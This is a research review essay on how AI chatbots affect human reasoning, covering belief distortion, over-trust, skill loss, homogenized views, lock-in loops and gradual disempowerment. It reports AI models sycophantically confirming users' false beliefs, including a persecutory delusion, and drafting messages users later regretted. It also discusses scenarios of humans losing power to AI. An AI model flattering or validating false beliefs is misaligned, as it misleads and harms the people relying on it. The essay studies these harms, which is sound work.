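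The best evidence is that a typical chatbot helps with ordinary practical decisions, but the stakes in these experiments were small and the conversations short. When people move away from their initial leaning, this is clearly an improvement only if a correct answer exists. Otherwise, it could just mean that people's choices are becoming more alike, which has its own downsides.

### Harm in real conversations

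An average benefit could hide serious harm to a few people. Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They searched for conversations that could give someone false beliefs, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their own values. One AI model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential for each kind of harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

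Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, the most common of the three, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In a typical severe case, an AI confirms a user's delusion that the government is plotting against them. Any moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If all chatbots together handle 100 million conversations a day and have the same rate as Claude, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

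The team also looked for signs of actual harm, not just the potential for it. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, in some cases acting on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In another 0.018%, they had acted in ways that seemed to go against their own values, typically by sending a message the AI had drafted, which they later regretted. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret a decision may never tell the chatbot.

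Sycophantic validation was the main cause of distorted beliefs, and outright fabrication was rare. Users usually already held the belief, asked the chatbot to confirm it, and built on it once the chatbot did. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share of thumbs-up ratings was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and for those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. It was lower than average for conversations in which users ended up regretting an action. People can give a low rating for a mistake they notice, but a false belief feels like any other belief, so ratings can't be relied on to correct it.

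The measurements are rough. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale, since "severe" counts as a match for "moderate". The researchers looked at single conversations instead of following people over time, and couldn't know what those people would have believed without AI. Someone who feels persecuted might have found equally bad confirmation on a web forum. Among conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kinds of people who leave ratings had changed.

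### Trusting wrong answers

Over-reliance can involve misplaced trust or loss of skill, and either can occur without the other. A new employee who has not yet developed a skill may trust a bad answer from AI, and a doctor may get excellent advice from AI for years while becoming worse at working alone.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School studied misplaced trust in AI. In three experiments, 1,372 people worked on reasoning puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. Some of them could consult an AI that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with access to the AI were 25 percentage points more accurate than people working alone when the AI was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Having the AI also made people more confident, even when it had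 misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback didn't remove the pattern.

By these numbers, if an AI is right with probability *p*, consulting it changes people's accuracy by an average of 25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) points. People therefore become more accurate overall whenever *p* is above 37.5%, and current assistants do far better than that on most everyday questions. At 95% accuracy, the average gain would be 23 points if people behaved as they did in the experiment.

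The remaining errors are dangerous because people who have stopped checking won't catch them, and many people who use the same model may make the same mistake. Tools built to improve reasoning have this problem too. People would probably trust a fact-checker that is right 95% of the time enough to accept its errors without checking. This supports the critics' worry about trusted tools, but it is also a reason to make tools show their sources and mark uncertain claims.

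### Losing skills

Losing a skill to technology is often harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The loss is serious if people need the skill to judge whether the technology is working, or if the technology is sometimes unavailable.

Doctors who get used to working with AI may do worse without it. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. For experienced doctors to fall 6 percentage points so quickly is alarming if AI caused it. But the researchers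 didn't assign anyone at random, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same period. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just paying less attention, which would be easier to correct.

The evidence from schools is stronger, because Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During mathematics practice, one group used a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version designed as a tutor, and a control group had only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the control group.

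Many students had used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, and they didn't realize they had learned less. The tutor gave hints instead of solutions. It also had the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from withholding answers and how much from better information. The tutor prevented the harm, but its large advantage during practice produced no measurable gain on the exam.

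A Stanford review of research on AI in education suggests that this pattern is fairly general. According to Education Week, students usually learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Of the 1,686 papers considered, only 52 (about 3%) had designs that could test cause and effect. Many of the others may report how well students perform, or how much they feel they have learned, while they still have the AI. In Bastani's experiment, both measures would have missed the harm. Developers of tools to improve reasoning could avoid the same mistake by also testing how well people reason after the tool is taken away.

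## Homogenized views and the loss of human influence over culture

AI could make a society worse at finding the truth even while making each person in it more accurate. Suppose a thousand people, working alone, each estimate how many houses a flood will damage. Each person is typically off by 20 houses, but their errors are unrelated, so the overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. The average of their estimates is typically off by only 20 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.6 houses.

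Now suppose everyone consults the same AI, and the typical error falls to 10 houses. An error of 8 comes from the AI and is the same for everybody, while each person's own error is 6, which combine to √(8² + 6²) = 10. Averaging removes the individual errors but leaves the shared one, so the average is now off by about 8. The group's average has become about 13 times less accurate even though each person is twice as accurate.

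The example exaggerates how well people do without AI, because human errors are never fully independent. People read the same newspapers and copy one another. If the thousand people had already shared an error of 10 houses, the AI would have improved their average. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) explains, in a review of research on advice, that combining opinions works best when the sources are independent. So the harm depends on whether AI makes people's errors more alike than they already were.

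### Whether different models make the same mistakes

AI models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much independence people can keep by using different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, in one set of benchmark results, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company raised this rate by only about 2 percentage points, so switching to a competitor's model would help little. More accurate models also agreed more often when they were wrong.

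*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that asking several models and taking the majority answer can be less accurate than asking the best one. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

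A better approach may be to keep human judgement separate from the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared giving people AI advice with having a person and an AI decide independently, with a human tiebreaker if they disagreed. The independent method did better overall, although following the AI can work better when it is much more accurate than the people. A tool for improving reasoning could keep the two separate by asking for the user's view before showing its own.

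### Similar output and less varied writing

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses to each request from each model. They reported 25 of the models in detail. They turned each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

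It is hard to know how worrying these numbers are, because any two answers to the same request will have a lot in common. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed some of the original data and found that even pairs of responses expressing different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of them exceeding 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, but less than that study suggested.

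The original study also had no human responses to compare with. About 90% of the metaphors for time in the data that Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human metaphors in a small pilot, but didn't use the results because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) does have a human comparison. Native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors without AI, with ideas from an AI, or with an AI that only helped them explain metaphors they had thought of themselves. The table shows how close each group's metaphors were to the group's average, so a higher number means less variety.

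| Writers | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI refined people's own ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native English speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Getting ideas from the AI reduced variety in both groups, and the non-native speakers' metaphors were no longer detectably more varied than the native speakers'. When the AI only refined people's own ideas, the metaphors stayed about as varied as without it, but the explanations became more alike. Independent raters generally scored writers as more creative when the AI had supplied the ideas, so individuals have a reason to get ideas from the AI even though doing so reduces variety overall.

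Dong and Yakura also had AI models play the participants, based on the participants' real backgrounds. Every simulated group produced less varied metaphors than every human group, and the most varied one reached 75% of the variety of people working without AI. This supports the claim, at least for metaphors, that models produce a narrower range of ideas than people do.

The same conflict between individual and collective benefit appeared in a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which AI ideas made short stories better but more alike. The increase in similarity was small, from about 90 to just under 91. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the experiment with ideas from a varied set of AI personas and found no significant increase. With only 97 stories, the study could have missed a small effect, but probably not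 one as large as the original. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that variety falls as more people adopt the same AI agent. It also found that more varied agents and closer interaction between person and AI help preserve variety, so developers can reduce the problem.

Outside experiments, the change may be mostly in style. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models made the writing simpler and more uniform but left the core content the same. Losing variety in style is a cultural loss, but it harms reasoning much less than losing variety in ideas.

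### Similar advice and similar beliefs

There is much less evidence that people's beliefs are becoming more alike. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people discussed policy with one of six AI models, and researchers measured how their views changed on 65 questions. The models had very similar effects on people's views, even though participants rated conversations with them quite differently. If the models share a bias, the views of people who use competing products may all shift in the same direction, and their ratings won't reveal it.

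But the changes also resembled those in deliberative polls, where citizens learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their opinions, so people may simply have been learning the same relevant facts. Moving in the same direction doesn't necessarily make people agree more. If everyone moves five points to the left, they are as far apart as before.

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gives more direct evidence. The ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together, although some of that convergence was an improvement. To identify harmful convergence, researchers would need to track whether people's remaining errors become more alike, which few studies do.

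### Feedback between users and models

Shared errors could become harder to correct over time. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns people's opinions and repeats them to users, who treat the answer as independent confirmation and become more confident. The next model learns from these more confident opinions, and its users count the same evidence again.

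In the mathematical version, one AI and *N* − 1 users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user keeps making imperfect observations of it and also updates on the AI's belief, while the AI updates on the beliefs of all the users. Let *a* be the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and *b* the weight each user gives the AI's, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Each round trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the influence of old opinions by (*N* − 1) × *a* × *b*. If this number is 1 or less, new observations eventually outweigh old opinions and everyone reaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the influence of old opinions grows exponentially while new evidence accumulates only steadily, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 users, this happens even if both weights are just above 0.1.

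How easily lock-in happens depends on how the AI combines opinions. If it averages them, so that *a* is 1 ÷ (*N* − 1), the formula reduces to *b*, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI more than themselves. This is unlikely for things people can see for themselves, but quite plausible for distant or technical questions. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything AI learns from sources other than people, both of which Qiu and colleagues say could work against lock-in.

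They also ran a simulation in which 100 AI-played people repeatedly consulted an AI authority that was secretly summarizing their own opinions. On all four topics, the group moved close to one extreme. The simulation shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but language models played every part and received no new evidence from outside.

The real-world data are mixed. Qiu and colleagues studied a year of chatbot conversations involving 167,062 users, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in what users wrote. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. When they followed the heaviest users individually, updates were estimated to reduce variety on all six measures, but only two results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues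 call this early evidence and don't know what caused the drops. The study also measured what people wrote about, which may differ from what they believed.

### How culture could stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. If AI replaces human labour and thinking, that dependence weakens, and people's influence over all three may weaken too.

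Culture has depended on human minds to create ideas, pass them on and select which ones survive. AI already creates a large amount of culture, and the experiments above show that this can reduce variety. There are also early examples of AI passing ideas on. Kulveit's later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, describes how, in 2024, Google's AI advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, based on an old Reddit joke. A journalist made the pizza and wrote about it, and AI systems then cited the article when recommending an eighth of a cup of glue. The bad idea had passed from AI to a person and back to AI, although people noticed the mistake and laughed at it.

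The step about selection is a forecast. Kulveit argues that human survival has always limited how harmful a lasting idea can be, because ideas needed living people to carry them. In 1856, for example, a prophecy persuaded many of the Xhosa people of southern Africa to kill about 400,000 cattle. Around 40,000 people starved, and the belief died out with the community that held it. Ideas that spread mainly between AI systems would not have this limit, just as a virus that spreads mainly in one species can be deadly to another. Kulveit thinks the most likely danger is ideas that persuade people to spend their resources on having AI spread them further.

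A reader objected that this argument would also apply to the Xhosa. Most of the world's ideas can spread without them, yet global culture hasn't evolved to destroy the Xhosa, who now number more than nine million. Another reader replied that such ideas could evolve without regard to people's welfare, rather than to harm people. That seems right, but it weakens the argument, because removing a limit on harmful ideas only makes them possible. Something else, such as competition for resources, would still have to make them common.

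Kulveit and colleagues think that changes in culture, the economy and the state could reinforce one another. Companies that replace workers with AI may earn more and spend more on shaping culture. If the culture then presents handing decisions to AI as progress, voters may not object. If they do object, a government that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to listen. This is also a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress, and *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* points out that the argument depends on how well institutions serve people today.

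Kulveit and colleagues' proposals include measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence, and strengthening people's own. Some of the proposals are for better reasoning tools, such as forecasting tools and AI delegates that represent people's interests. But in the later essay, Kulveit admits to having no great solutions for culture. If culture has changed what people want, a vote or a loyal assistant may only help them get what they now want.

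### Whether consumers, competition or AI advisers would correct the drift

The most detailed criticism comes from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if AI produces most culture, people will still own the wealth and decide what to consume. He also argues that people whom AI exploits will visibly do badly, and that others will copy those who are flourishing.

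Kulveit replied that consumers' preferences come largely from culture, so whoever produces most of the culture can shape demand as well as supply. For example, people in India and Pakistan with very little money run anonymous accounts that influence political discussion in the United States and what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson answered that humans would still own the AI systems producing the culture. But ownership may not help much, since people already produce clickbait when it pays.

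Consumer choice probably works best against harm that people can see, as the user ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest.

Another commenter thought competition would help. The French court read Voltaire, who was hostile to its power, partly because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. AI could make witty writing easy to produce, so even if supporters of human control funded only 1% of the content, it might be about as engaging as the rest. People would then still have access to more than one side, but they would also have an endless supply of whatever they already liked to hear.

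Davidson puts more weight on AI advisers. If developers align AI, leaders will be able to ask truthful systems where events are heading, and will have strong reasons to cooperate if they are told that everyone will lose power. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson then tried to argue the other side. People may prefer AI that flatters them and their political allies, and companies may stop offering truthful systems that make them look bad. The few people who still used truthful AI might fail to convince anyone else. Davidson found this argument more convincing than expected but still thought the outcome unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Dai raised the same uncertainty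 about whether it would carry over to philosophy and long-range strategy.

Even perfectly loyal AI advisers might not solve problems of cooperation. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of its authors asked whether these problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and wasn't certain of the answer. In an arms race, AI diplomats might negotiate a settlement, or they might find cleverer threats that prevent one. If cooperation becomes harder, tools that only help individuals reason will leave the problem unsolved, and tools that help rivals verify each other's claims and keep agreements will matter more.
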